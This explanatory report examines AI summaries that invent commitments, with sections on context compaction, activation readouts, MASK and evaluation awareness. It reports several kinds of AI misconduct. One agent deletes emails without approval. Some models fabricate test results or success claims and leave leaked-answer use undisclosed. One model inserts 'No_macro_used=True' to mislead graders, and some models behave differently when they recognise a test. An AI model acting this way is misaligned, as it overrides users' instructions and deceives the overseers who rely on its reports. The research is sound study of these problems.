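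Source-Judged Compaction checks where an entry came from rather than whether it is right, so it keeps entries that draw wrong conclusions from real tool outputs and deletes correct entries that have no source. In one AppWorld task, it removed a note that limited a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the limit again from the original instructions, but MiniMax-M3 didn't, and failed in two of three runs.

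The method is also untested in the situation that matters most for approvals, because in both benchmarks the user gives one instruction at the start and it stays visible. Min and Chen point out that in a longer conversation, the user's earlier messages would also have to count as sources. Otherwise, the judge might delete Dana's instruction to wait for legal because it came from Dana rather than a tool.

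### A confirmation from a program that never finished

A false statement about finished work can last longer than a false plan. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (Tamba, 2026) describes how this happened in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system stopped some commands that ran for too long, but they had already printed some output. The compaction summaries recorded this partial output as confirmed results, and later sessions relied on it without checking.

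In the case that *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* documents most fully, a summary reported that two rounds of a job had completed successfully, but the results file contained 11 error messages and no successful entries. A later session, using a different version of Claude, inherited the claim. Tamba compares this to confusing a reading on an instrument's display with a saved reading.

The summary had some basis, since lines about the job had appeared on the screen. But the command had also returned a code showing that the system had stopped it, so the full record didn't support the claim that it had finished. Partial information of this kind most often led to fabrication when researchers broke agents' tools on purpose.

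Source-Judged Compaction would probably not have caught the error. The entry contained information from a tool's output, which is enough to pass the check. After that, the previous summary would count as a source, and the claim could pass every later check on that basis alone. Opening the results file would have exposed the error.

Tamba found four such errors in 48 hours of work but doesn't estimate how often they happen in general.

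### Instructions that disappear

Compaction can also lose an instruction that the user really gave. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) studied a single coding session in which a decision the agent had made was missing after compaction, and the agent's behaviour changed. When a condition is lost, the effect can be the same as that of an invented approval.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an email inbox. They told an agent running on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to review the inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent was able to delete emails. Once the record passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

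The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the instruction (about 37%). Comparing these two rates is better than comparing deletions before and after compaction, because the message to continue came only after compaction and might have prompted some deletions by itself.

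In a session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary changed the task as well as dropping the condition. The user had asked for suggestions, but the summary gave the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. The summary of Dana's call had likewise made a tentative step definite and dropped its condition. The agent had also committed to its user that it would wait, and the summary in effect removed that commitment without the user's consent.

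To measure the problem more widely, Wang and colleagues built a set of tests called CONPACT. They wrote 15 instructions that limit how a task may proceed and inserted them into long records of chats, tool use and online research. They then compacted the records and used a model to judge whether each instruction was still there. On average, only 17% survived. Two of the methods don't write a summary and kept none of the instructions, which lowers the average, but the methods that use a language model also lost many. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. More instructions survived in shorter records, with about 90% surviving in tool-use records of 10,000 tokens.

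*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found much lower losses in real use. It took 44 coding sessions between people and agents, used a model to list 269 constraints the users had set, and checked whether the next summary kept them. The summaries kept 81%. The most common constraints were requirements for what the software should do, and the summaries kept 93.8% of those. But they dropped 35.9% of instructions about how the agent should work and 36.8% of those that put something off limits.

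The two studies' results differ partly because they count different things. A required feature is part of the task itself, so a compressor that focuses on finishing the task would tend to keep it. CONPACT covers only side instructions, which did worst in the real sessions too. Its artificial set-up probably adds to the losses, since an inserted instruction may have nothing to do with the text around it, and the chat records each combined more than 100 unrelated conversations. But the set-up can't explain all of the losses. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that were already part of real programming tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. "Don't act until I tell you to" is an instruction about how to work, so it is probably at greater risk of being lost than a request for a feature.

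Wang and colleagues propose storing such instructions outside the summary. A separate program extracts them from the conversation and adds them back after each compaction. This kept more than 90% of the instructions in all three types of record, while telling the compressor to preserve them kept fewer than 40% in the chat records. With the extracted instructions in place, models chose the permitted action in 93.4% to 96.3% of cases, but they were choosing between two written answers, not working through a task. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions even though the user repeated the instruction right after compaction.

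## Is a fabricated commitment a lie?

Lying is usually defined in philosophy as stating something you believe to be false, intending someone else to believe it. A person who says something false makes an honest error if they believe it and have taken reasonable care. A third kind of speaker is careless about truth and says whatever suits the occasion.

Suppose three human note-takers each wrote "Dana will send revised pricing by Friday". One misheard her. Another stopped listening and wrote down what account managers usually promise. The third heard her say "might" but wrote "will" to make the deal look more certain. Only the third lied, although Omar reads the same sentence in each case. Whether a note-taker lied depends on what they believed Dana said on the call, so the third lied even if Dana privately meant to send new prices.

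These distinctions are harder to apply to a language model, because it is unclear whether a model has beliefs or intentions. Some evidence from coding and other agent tasks suggests that a model can register that it is making something up while it writes, but no published study seems to have tested for this in meeting summaries.

### What a summary tells its reader

A summary implicitly assures readers that it reports what the source says, and they rely on that assurance because they read the summary instead of the transcript. An invented promise breaks the assurance, whatever produced it. Similarly, a court interpreter who adds a sentence to a witness's answer, whether because of tiredness or a bribe, has failed at the job.

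A model can't answer for a summary's accuracy as a person can, so in practice whoever supplies or forwards the summary vouches for it. If Dana's colleague sends the notes to Omar without reading them, the colleague has been careless about the truth in the ordinary sense, even if the software simply made a mistake.

A model can mislead a reader by leaving something out, without stating anything false. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solutions had leaked into the files, and the model used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. By the definition above, not telling the user isn't a lie. Dropping the condition from Dana's offer is different, because "Dana will look at pricing" is a false statement about what she offered.

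### Error, indifference or knowing fabrication

One position is that a fabricated commitment is an error, and that calling it a "lie" or "dishonest" is misleading. A model computes likely next words, which doesn't require a wish to deceive. It can invent a promise because a hedge was lost in summarizing or because a form required an entry. An equally good argument, if not a better one, is that a developer who looks for a motive may overlook the "Due date" field that caused the problem.

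The error account is most plausible when the model can't detect that the information is missing. Usman's experiment with answer formats poses a problem for it, because GPT-5.5 almost always acknowledged the gap in prose but filled it in when a form required an entry. A defender of the account can reply that the model may have detected the gap when writing prose but not when completing the form.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, argue that chatbots are better described as indifferent to the truth than as lying. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who observed that a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. They argue that a chatbot's purpose is to produce text that reads like human writing, so its true and false sentences come from the same process. On this view, a summary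 that gets Dana's offer right is no more honest than one that gets it wrong. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also object to the word "hallucination", because it suggests that the model tried to perceive something and failed.

Frankfurt's bullshitter can know the truth and still not let it decide what he says. Recent models do respond to evidence, but a model that reports a gap only when its instructions allow it fits that description quite closely. GPT-5, for example, almost stopped inventing evidence about an old letter once its instructions allowed it to report that there was none.

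According to the remaining position, some fabrication is knowing, meaning that the model internally represents the content as invented while presenting it as fact. This is a weaker charge than lying because it doesn't require an intention to deceive. Reading the output can't settle whether a fabrication was knowing, since an invented sentence looks the same either way.

### Turning activations into text

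While a language model processes text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn one of these lists into a few short passages of English. They use two additional models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers, producing an estimate ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the estimate close to the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

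FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing that average, and 1 means perfect recovery. The versions built for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions carried much of the information in the activations.

The formula doesn't require the description to be readable or true. To get readable English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, a prompt they acknowledge "leads the witness". When a readout describes a model's thoughts, some of the phrasing may therefore come from this training.

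### The simulation that never ran

Anthropic used the method on the model it released as Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. An investigator program based on Claude read transcripts along with the readouts and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote.

In one transcript, a coding conversation, the model could not run code. It rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, offered two strategies, and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", though it had run nothing. According to the readouts at those words, the model "never actually ran it in the session", and one readout included the description "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary" for the passage. If the readouts are accurate, the model knowingly fabricated the result, so the claim should not be called an error.

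Whether the model meant to deceive the user is a further question. In an earlier case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had calculated that a sum came to 491, but a rigged tool returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The readouts referred to deception only at the word where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to hide it. In another case, which looks more like a lie, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its work. The readouts described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

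However, Anthropic also found transcripts in which the model took a consequential step that the user hadn't asked for, and the readouts represented the user as having approved it. If the model then reported the approval, its statement would match its internal state. The statement would be an error rather than a lie, however serious, and a perfect lie detector would miss it. The quotation that Fable 5.1 attributed to a user during Anthropic's monitoring could be either a lie or an error, because the published account covers only what the model wrote.

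In another pattern on Anthropic's list, the model represented a caveat as important but left it out of its answer. This resembles a summary dropping "if legal agrees".

These findings show that such states can occur, but not how often. Anthropic ran the analysis on transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, not the released version. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people then reviewed those patterns. Anthropic doesn't regard any of them as a sign of significant misalignment.

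### How far to trust the readouts

The readouts are also model-written summaries, and they contain inventions. One readout, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring words. The browser-game readouts meet both criteria, since invention is their main theme and more than one phrase expresses it. However, the researchers could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was aware of.

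The most relevant test so far is by Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They wrote 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up an identifier or checking a status, that were impossible because required information was missing. They kept the cases where Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, reliably made up the missing value and didn't disclose it. They took 48 readouts from the invented passage in each case, and a model judge scored how clearly each one indicated fabrication. Some readouts were explicit, with phrases such as "mock license records". Readouts from transcripts without fabrication triggered a false alarm about 1% of the time.

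That low rate suggests that the readouts don't simply describe everything as fake. But results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing chose not to use this test to compare versions of the method. The study also isn't independent, because Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop the original method, and Bazzani did the work during an Anthropic fellowship.

In an outside audit, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) examined a publicly released autoencoder for another Qwen model. He changed each of 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale from chance to perfect reconstruction, but the score detectably depended on only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. Paraphrasing the descriptions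 did little harm, while hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction, so it depended mostly on their general meaning. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular phrase, such as "never actually ran it", is true.

Researchers also disagree about whether further training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the rate grows in three families of open models, and they propose a different training signal that slows the growth.

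Even an accurate readout may not report the model's own view. Anyone who read the browser-game conversation could tell that no simulation had run, because the model had no tool to run one. The verbaliser may have drawn the same conclusion and supplied the word "fabricated" itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises this possibility for activation-reading methods in general, because an activation may preserve enough of the input text for the verbaliser to answer from that text and its own knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites the same study as showing that such methods often report the verbaliser's knowledge instead of the monitored model's. It adds that a verbaliser built from the same base model as the monitored one shares its prior knowledge, which makes it hard to tell whose knowledge a readout reflects.

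This objection has limited force. The verbaliser receives only a single activation, not the conversation, so any clue it used must have been present in the model's state as the model wrote the sentence. That would show that the information was available to the model, but not that the model used it.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) also argue, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a description can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it and still be wrong about what the activation does. They prefer tests that change an internal state and check whether the output changes as predicted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some of these tests. In one, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a readout, which altered the model's choice of numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but argue that the state could be a belief, a representation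 of the instructions, or just a tendency towards certain outputs. In the browser game example, the state might represent a familiar kind of text, the plausible but invented test report, rather than the model's judgement of its own conduct. Researchers could test this by suppressing the "never ran it" state and checking whether the model became more or less likely to admit that it hadn't tested the code.

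### MASK and honesty under pressure

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) tests honesty without looking inside the model. A user or system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) pushes the model towards a claim, and the tester compares what the model states with the belief it expresses when asked separately. The score is the share of cases in which the two don't conflict. A model that sincerely holds a false belief can therefore score as honest, which separates honesty from accuracy.

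Anthropic ran 904 of these prompts on Mythos 5.1, which scored lower than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Its score dropped because it more often followed system prompts that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but classed them as "low-harm".

This doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 invents more commitments. People who ask for a summary don't normally ask for falsehoods. In Anthropic's broader behavioural tests, the model was also less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. MASK would also miss a summariser that misread "might" as "will" and gave the same answer when asked separately.

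The score matters more when the instructions encourage a slant. A sales software vendor might tell its summariser to keep the tone positive and emphasise next steps. A model that treats a slightly firmer promise as harmless could then write "will", even though it would correctly answer "might" if asked. This is a guess, since MASK applies much more direct pressure, but it would be easy to test.

### Asking the model afterwards

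MASK's design can be adapted to summaries. A researcher would have a model summarise many calls, find the invented commitments, and then open a new session with the same model and the same transcript. There the researcher would ask, "Did Dana agree to send revised pricing?" The new session matters because a model that can see its own summary might simply defend it. Combined with readouts from the moment of writing, the answers would separate the three positions:

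| Answer in the new session | Readouts from the original writing | Position it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The call contains the promise | No sign of invention | Error |
| The call doesn't contain the promise | No sign of invention | Indifference |
| The call doesn't contain the promise | The promise appears as invented | Knowing fabrication |

The second row is the least certain, because readouts can miss things. A model may also read more carefully when asked about a single sentence than when summarising an hour of talk. In that case, the second row would be closer to a slip of attention than to indifference. Repeating the test with a six-line call like Dana's would help, since it contains little to overlook.

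The researcher would also have to ask about genuine commitments, in case the model denies everything. Suppose it denies 80 of 100 invented commitments and 10 of 100 genuine ones. The gap of 70 percentage points measures how well it can tell them apart, since a model that denied 80 of each would show no such ability.

No published study seems to have done this with meeting summaries, and the closest evidence is mixed. Claude models that had not disclosed using leaked answers mostly admitted it when asked directly, which suggests they had access to the information. But agents in Min and Chen's experiments often did worse when the model that wrote a summary also judged which entries had a source. Some models may be unable to recognise their own inventions, as the error account would predict.

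Asking the model a follow-up question has two weaknesses, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out in another setting. The model may work out something in its answer that it hadn't worked out earlier, and it may not answer honestly. They argue that readouts suffer less from both problems, but readouts also have a weakness as evidence of motive. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several readout methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

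### When a model recognises the test

Any of these tests can go wrong if the model recognises it as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such recognition in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. In seven of those ten evaluations, the model never wrote that it was being tested. On ordinary programming work, 4% of transcripts showed such signs, and both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations.

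Models seem to recognise tests more often than before. According to its system card, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. These numbers also depend on readouts and a model judge. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) discusses the figures and mainly objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

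A small experiment suggests that telling some models they are being tested can greatly reduce their cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. In related tests, Fable 5.2 at first seemed almost perfectly honest, but a closer look showed that it had misreported numbers in its own code. The differences were small but changed what the code did, and a reader relying only on the model's summaries would have missed the cheating.

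Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if nothing real seems to be at stake. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

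Whether a model treats a conversation as staged also affects whether "lie" is the right word. If it does, an invented result is closer to fiction than to an attempt to deceive someone. In the proposed follow-up test, asking only about suspicious promises would reveal to the model what the test is for. A researcher would do better to use real calls and mix the question about Dana's pricing with routine ones, such as who attended and when Omar presents his budget.

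## What are the consequences for a business that relies on the summary?

Software may copy an invented promise from the summary into several other records before anyone acts on it. Most of the people who see it there weren't on the call, and those who were can misremember what was said. A recent experiment suggests that reading a false summary makes this more likely. If nobody catches the promise, the consequences depend mostly on what it concerns.

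### From the summary to the customer

Suppose Dana's company has connected its meeting assistant to its customer record, the database where sales staff log their dealings with each client. The false sentence about pricing could then turn up in four places:

| Place | What it might read | Who sees it | What might expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Dana will send revised pricing by Friday." | Dana and Lena | Their memory of the call |
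| Customer record | "Next step: revised pricing. Due: Friday." | Dana's manager and the finance team | The lack of any approval from legal |
| Task list | "Send Omar revised pricing." | Dana, or whoever prepares quotes | Dana's memory of what she offered |
| Message | "As promised, you'll have revised pricing by Friday." | Dana before she sends it, then Omar | Omar's memory of a vaguer offer |

Four readers offer less protection than they appear to, because the manager and the finance team have only the summary to compare the entry with. If Dana is the only person who could recognise the mistake, and she has a 50% chance of doing so, it gets through half the time. If all four readers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting it, it would get through only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

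The copies can also seem to confirm each other. If Dana doubts the task on her list, she may open the customer record, find the same promise there, and conclude that she forgot making it, even though both entries came from one sentence in the summary. Correcting the summary at this point may not correct either entry.

The message matters most because sending it turns a false note about a promise into a written promise from Dana's company. Omar may notice that the message is firmer than what he heard, but he has little reason to complain about a possible better price, and he may assume that legal has agreed in the meantime. He would object much sooner to "Omar will sign the renewal by Friday". Customers are therefore least likely to correct the errors that cost the vendor money.

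If an AI agent works through the task list and sends its own messages, Omar could be the first person to read the promise.

### Do people who were on the call check?

Dana can catch the error only if she reads the summary carefully. In *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something*, Saunders cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. The workers said they gave real scrutiny to AI output about 59% of the time. A common reason for not checking was that the task seemed trivial, and the researchers gave a summary of meeting minutes as an example. Only 23 of the 319 had ever checked a source that a tool cited.

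Some attendees may also have missed the sentence in question. Saunders describes a trial that randomly allocated licences for Microsoft's assistant among 7,137 workers at 66 companies. People who had the tool were more likely to join meetings over five minutes late and to leave over ten minutes early. Saunders thinks this was because they could count on the recap. Anyone who leaves early may miss when people repeat what they have agreed to do.

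### A car accident and a road sign

To check the summary, even a careful reader who heard the whole call needs an accurate memory of it. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether a wrong summary can distort that memory. The study used two 25-second animated clips. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and meets the driver. The only important difference is that one clip shows a stop sign and the other shows a yield sign.

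The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarise each clip five times, making 20 summaries. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the prompt asked for at least 300 factual, neutral words without speculation. All 20 summaries contained errors, between 7 and 21 each, counting omissions:

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Central details left out, on average | 51.6% |
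| Summaries that didn't mention the collision | 19 of 20 |
| Summaries with an important detail wrong | 65% |
| Summaries with a less important detail wrong | 90% |
| Summaries that added something not in the clip | 60% |

*Errors in the 20 video summaries, from Sim, Eiger and Kohno's study.*

The additions included extra vehicles and pedestrians. One summary stated that the pedestrian never entered the road.

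These figures are a poor guide to call summaries. The study used only two clips and one prompt, and describing a video is a different task from summarizing a transcript. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's articles when that test began.

The second part of the study is more relevant, and the fullest account of its participants is in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Khusainov, 2026), a Russian medical news report. The researchers recruited US adults online. Of the 360 who started, 331 finished, and the main analysis covers the 328 who passed the attention checks.

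Each participant watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it, adapted from one of ChatGPT's better attempts. For some participants, the researchers had swapped the road sign. They told some that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Everyone then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original video.

| Summary the participant read | Correct about the sign |
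|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.6% |
| Misleading | 44.8% |
| Misleading, supposedly by AI | 46.3% |
| Misleading, supposedly by a person | 43.4% |

*Memory of the road sign. The last two rows divide up the second.*

The false detail raised the share of wrong answers from 16.4% to 55.2%. The odds of a correct answer were about six times as high with the accurate summary. If the false detail had no effect, a gap this large would arise less than once in a thousand times. Participants averaged 91.4% on the other 11 questions, so they hadn't simply forgotten the video.

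The result doesn't prove that the summary erased anyone's memory of the sign. Someone who never noticed the sign could only guess or rely on the summary, and relying on it would make them right in the group that read the accurate summary and wrong in the other. People who read the accurate summary had also just seen the correct answer, so 83.6% may overstate how many would have remembered it unaided. For a business, it hardly matters whether an attendee forgot a detail or never noticed it, because in either case they can't correct the record.

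In the study covered by Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), labeling the text as AI-written clearly didn't solve the problem of distorted memory. Neither people's trust in AI nor how often they used chatbots made a significant difference. The article's conclusion that knowing AI wrote the text gave readers no protection at all is too strong, because with roughly 80 people in each of the two groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten points in either direction.

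Scepticism may not help much either. *First Impressions* (2026) gave people AI summaries alongside user reviews. Participants said they preferred the reviews, but the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it the more influential. A salesperson who distrusts the notetaker could still act on its notes.

### How well does a road sign stand in for a promise?

Dana has some advantages over the participants, who watched strangers in a cartoon accident and could rely only on memory. She made the remark herself, has a professional interest in what she offers customers, and can open the transcript.

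Dana's task is harder in other ways. The researchers asked directly about the sign and told participants to answer from the original video. Nobody asks Dana whether she said "might" or "will", so she has to notice the discrepancy herself while skimming. An hour's conversation also has far more to remember than a short clip. People tend to remember the gist of a conversation for longer than its exact words, so a "might" is easy to forget.

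Timing probably matters too. SmarterArticles describes experiments from 1978 by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues, in which 1,242 people saw slides of a similar accident. False information about the sign distorted people's memories more when they received it just before the memory test than straight after the slides. If the same is true of calls, Dana is safer reading the summary when it arrives, a minute or two after the call, than on Thursday while she prepares her follow-up. In the new experiment, everyone read the summary a day or two later and took the test straight afterwards.

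An earlier experiment used written material, which is closer to a transcript. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that people who chatted with an AI that added small falsehoods had more false memories and fewer correct ones. According to *Slip Through the Chat*, an online account of the experiment, participants read articles on subjects such as Thai politics, then either read an AI summary or discussed the article with an AI. Misleading conversations made false memories 2.92 times as likely as reading the article alone, while misleading summaries had a much smaller effect. So a drop of 39 points is unlikely to be typical of every false summary.

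These studies undermine the assumption that people who attended a meeting will catch a fabricated commitment in its summary, but they don't measure how often attendees do. None tested people's memory of their own promises.

### Can a summary bind the company?

An internal summary doesn't normally bind the company, because a contract depends on what the parties said and did towards each other. In common-law countries such as the United States, Canada and England, a court asks how a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood those words and actions, so the fact that the company sent a message matters much more than whether a program drafted it.

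If Dana's company sent Omar the minutes of the call, he would struggle to argue that they misled him, because he heard her hedge. He would have a stronger argument if the company sent a new message promising revised pricing, because legal could have agreed to it since the call. Omar's finance director, who wasn't on the call, would have even less reason to doubt the message.

Even so, Omar might not be able to enforce the promise. He gave nothing in return for it, "revised pricing" doesn't specify a price, and many business contracts allow changes only in a signed document. But courts sometimes enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and was worse off as a result. If Omar turned down a competitor's offer because of the message, he would have a better argument. The rules vary between jurisdictions.

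An invented approval can also bind the company if someone relies on it to sign a contract. Suppose the customer record wrongly states that legal has agreed to a discount, and Dana's manager signs a renewal at that price. The signature is still real, and Omar had no way of knowing that the approval was false.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a useful comparison, although it concerned a chatbot's answer and not a summary. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduced fare after the trip, and was refused.

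Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this because the chatbot was part of the company's website. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page of the site over another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

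The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it depended on Moffatt having relied on the answer and lost money. Omar's case would be closest to Moffatt's if software sent him the false promise and he acted on it. The comparison is weakest while the promise exists only in Dana's internal notes, since Omar can't rely on a promise he has never seen.

### When does the record count as evidence?

A dispute over what Dana offered would probably depend on the evidence of the call. In April 2026, a federal court in California considered a related problem in *Camarillo Hospitality v. G6 Hospitality*. Camarillo, which runs hotels under G6's Motel 6 and Studio 6 brands, accused G6 of withholding money from online bookings.

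*California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause Regarding Civil Contempt*, by the law firm Lathrop GPM, describes what happened after the court ordered the two sides to meet and narrow their dispute. Otter automatically transcribed the Microsoft Teams meeting, and Camarillo filed the transcripts, arguing that they contained admissions by G6. G6's lawyer responded that the transcripts showed someone had recorded him without his consent, in breach of California law. According to Saunders, nobody at the meeting had started the recording or knew that it was running.

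Judge Jennifer Thurston refused to consider the transcripts because "no party has made any effort to demonstrate its accuracy or trustworthiness". Lathrop GPM adds that neither side seemed to know how Otter worked. The court still ordered G6 to release $406,958 within 48 hours or explain why it shouldn't be held in contempt. Buchalter's *Camarillo Hospitality LLC v. G6 Hospitality LLC* (2026) notes that nobody disputed G6's failure to release the money, so the court didn't need the transcripts for that order.

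Courts could still accept such transcripts despite the order. A party might have succeeded by comparing the transcript with the recording, or by showing that the system produces accurate results. A summary would need more support, because someone would have to show both that the transcript matches the recording and that the summary matches the transcript. Even if a court doesn't rely on the summary, the other side's lawyers could ask Dana why her company's records contain a promise she denies making.

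Her best defence is the recording, but companies have good reasons to delete recordings. In ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), an Associated Press report from July, professionals worry most about where notetaking companies store the data and for how long. If a company deletes the audio and transcript but keeps the summary, it no longer has the proof that nobody made the promise in it.

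Notes can also reach a court against a company's wishes. The same report describes a New York case where a judge ordered a defendant to give prosecutors documents he had created for his lawyers, because he had shared them with Anthropic's Claude. Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer, won't discuss anything substantive until the notetaker is off.

### Who answers for the mistake?

If a customer suffers a loss, the company that sent the message will usually be held responsible. Blaming the software may help little, as Air Canada's defence shows. Whether the company can recover its loss from the vendor depends largely on their contract. Vendors commonly cap their liability and make the buyer responsible for checking the output, so the company may have to bear most of the cost itself.

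People inside the company are likely to blame Dana because her name is on the promise. If the software also drafted and sent the message, she may have had less to do with the mistake than whoever connected the notetaker to the customer record.

### Time saved and promises missed

Vendors sell notetakers as a way to save time and help people take part in meetings. According to the Associated Press report, one can deliver a recap and a to-do list seconds after an hour-long call. Amy Dufrane, who runs HRCI, which provides training for human resources staff, thinks companies shouldn't use them at all. Like most objections in the report, hers concerns the risk to confidential information, not false promises.

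In the trial at 66 companies, regular users of Microsoft's assistant spent about 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, but their time in meetings didn't change significantly. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes the finding on meetings more believable. However, a sales team may save more time writing up calls afterwards than in the calls themselves.

To see how the losses might compare, suppose a company produces 10,000 call summaries a month, somewhat fewer than NatWest does. If 1% contain one invented promise each, that makes 100. If staff catch 70% of them, 30 remain. With N summaries, a share p containing an invented promise, a share c of those caught, and an average loss L, the expected monthly loss is:

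N × p × (1 − c) × L = 30 × L

Both percentages are assumptions. The average loss is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what the promises are about. The table shows one possible mix of promises, with invented costs that already account for customers who never act on the promise.

| Invented promise | Missed per month | Average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To send a document or arrange a call | 18 | $20 | $360 |
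| To meet a deadline | 7 | $200 | $1,400 |
| To offer a discount | 4 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| To add a contract term, such as a year's free support | 1 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| **Total** | **30** | **$1,725** | **$51,760** |

One in 30 promises accounts for 77% of the loss. Raising the catch rate from 70% to 80% for every type of promise would save about $17,000 a month, while catching half of the contract terms that staff now miss would save $20,000.

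If each summary saves five minutes of typing, and an hour of staff time costs $40, the software saves about $33,000 a month. That is less than the expected loss, but nearly three times the loss from the other 29 promises. Staff would also make mistakes if they wrote the notes themselves, so only the software's additional errors should count against it. Whether the notetaker pays for itself therefore depends mainly on how often it invents the most expensive kind of promise. That rate is also the hardest to measure, because such promises are rare.

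The company might not notice the problem for some time. If it misses an average of one invented contract term a month, and these errors occur independently, about 37% of months will have none and 26% will have two or more. A one-month trial of the software could easily miss the error responsible for most of the cost.

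## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

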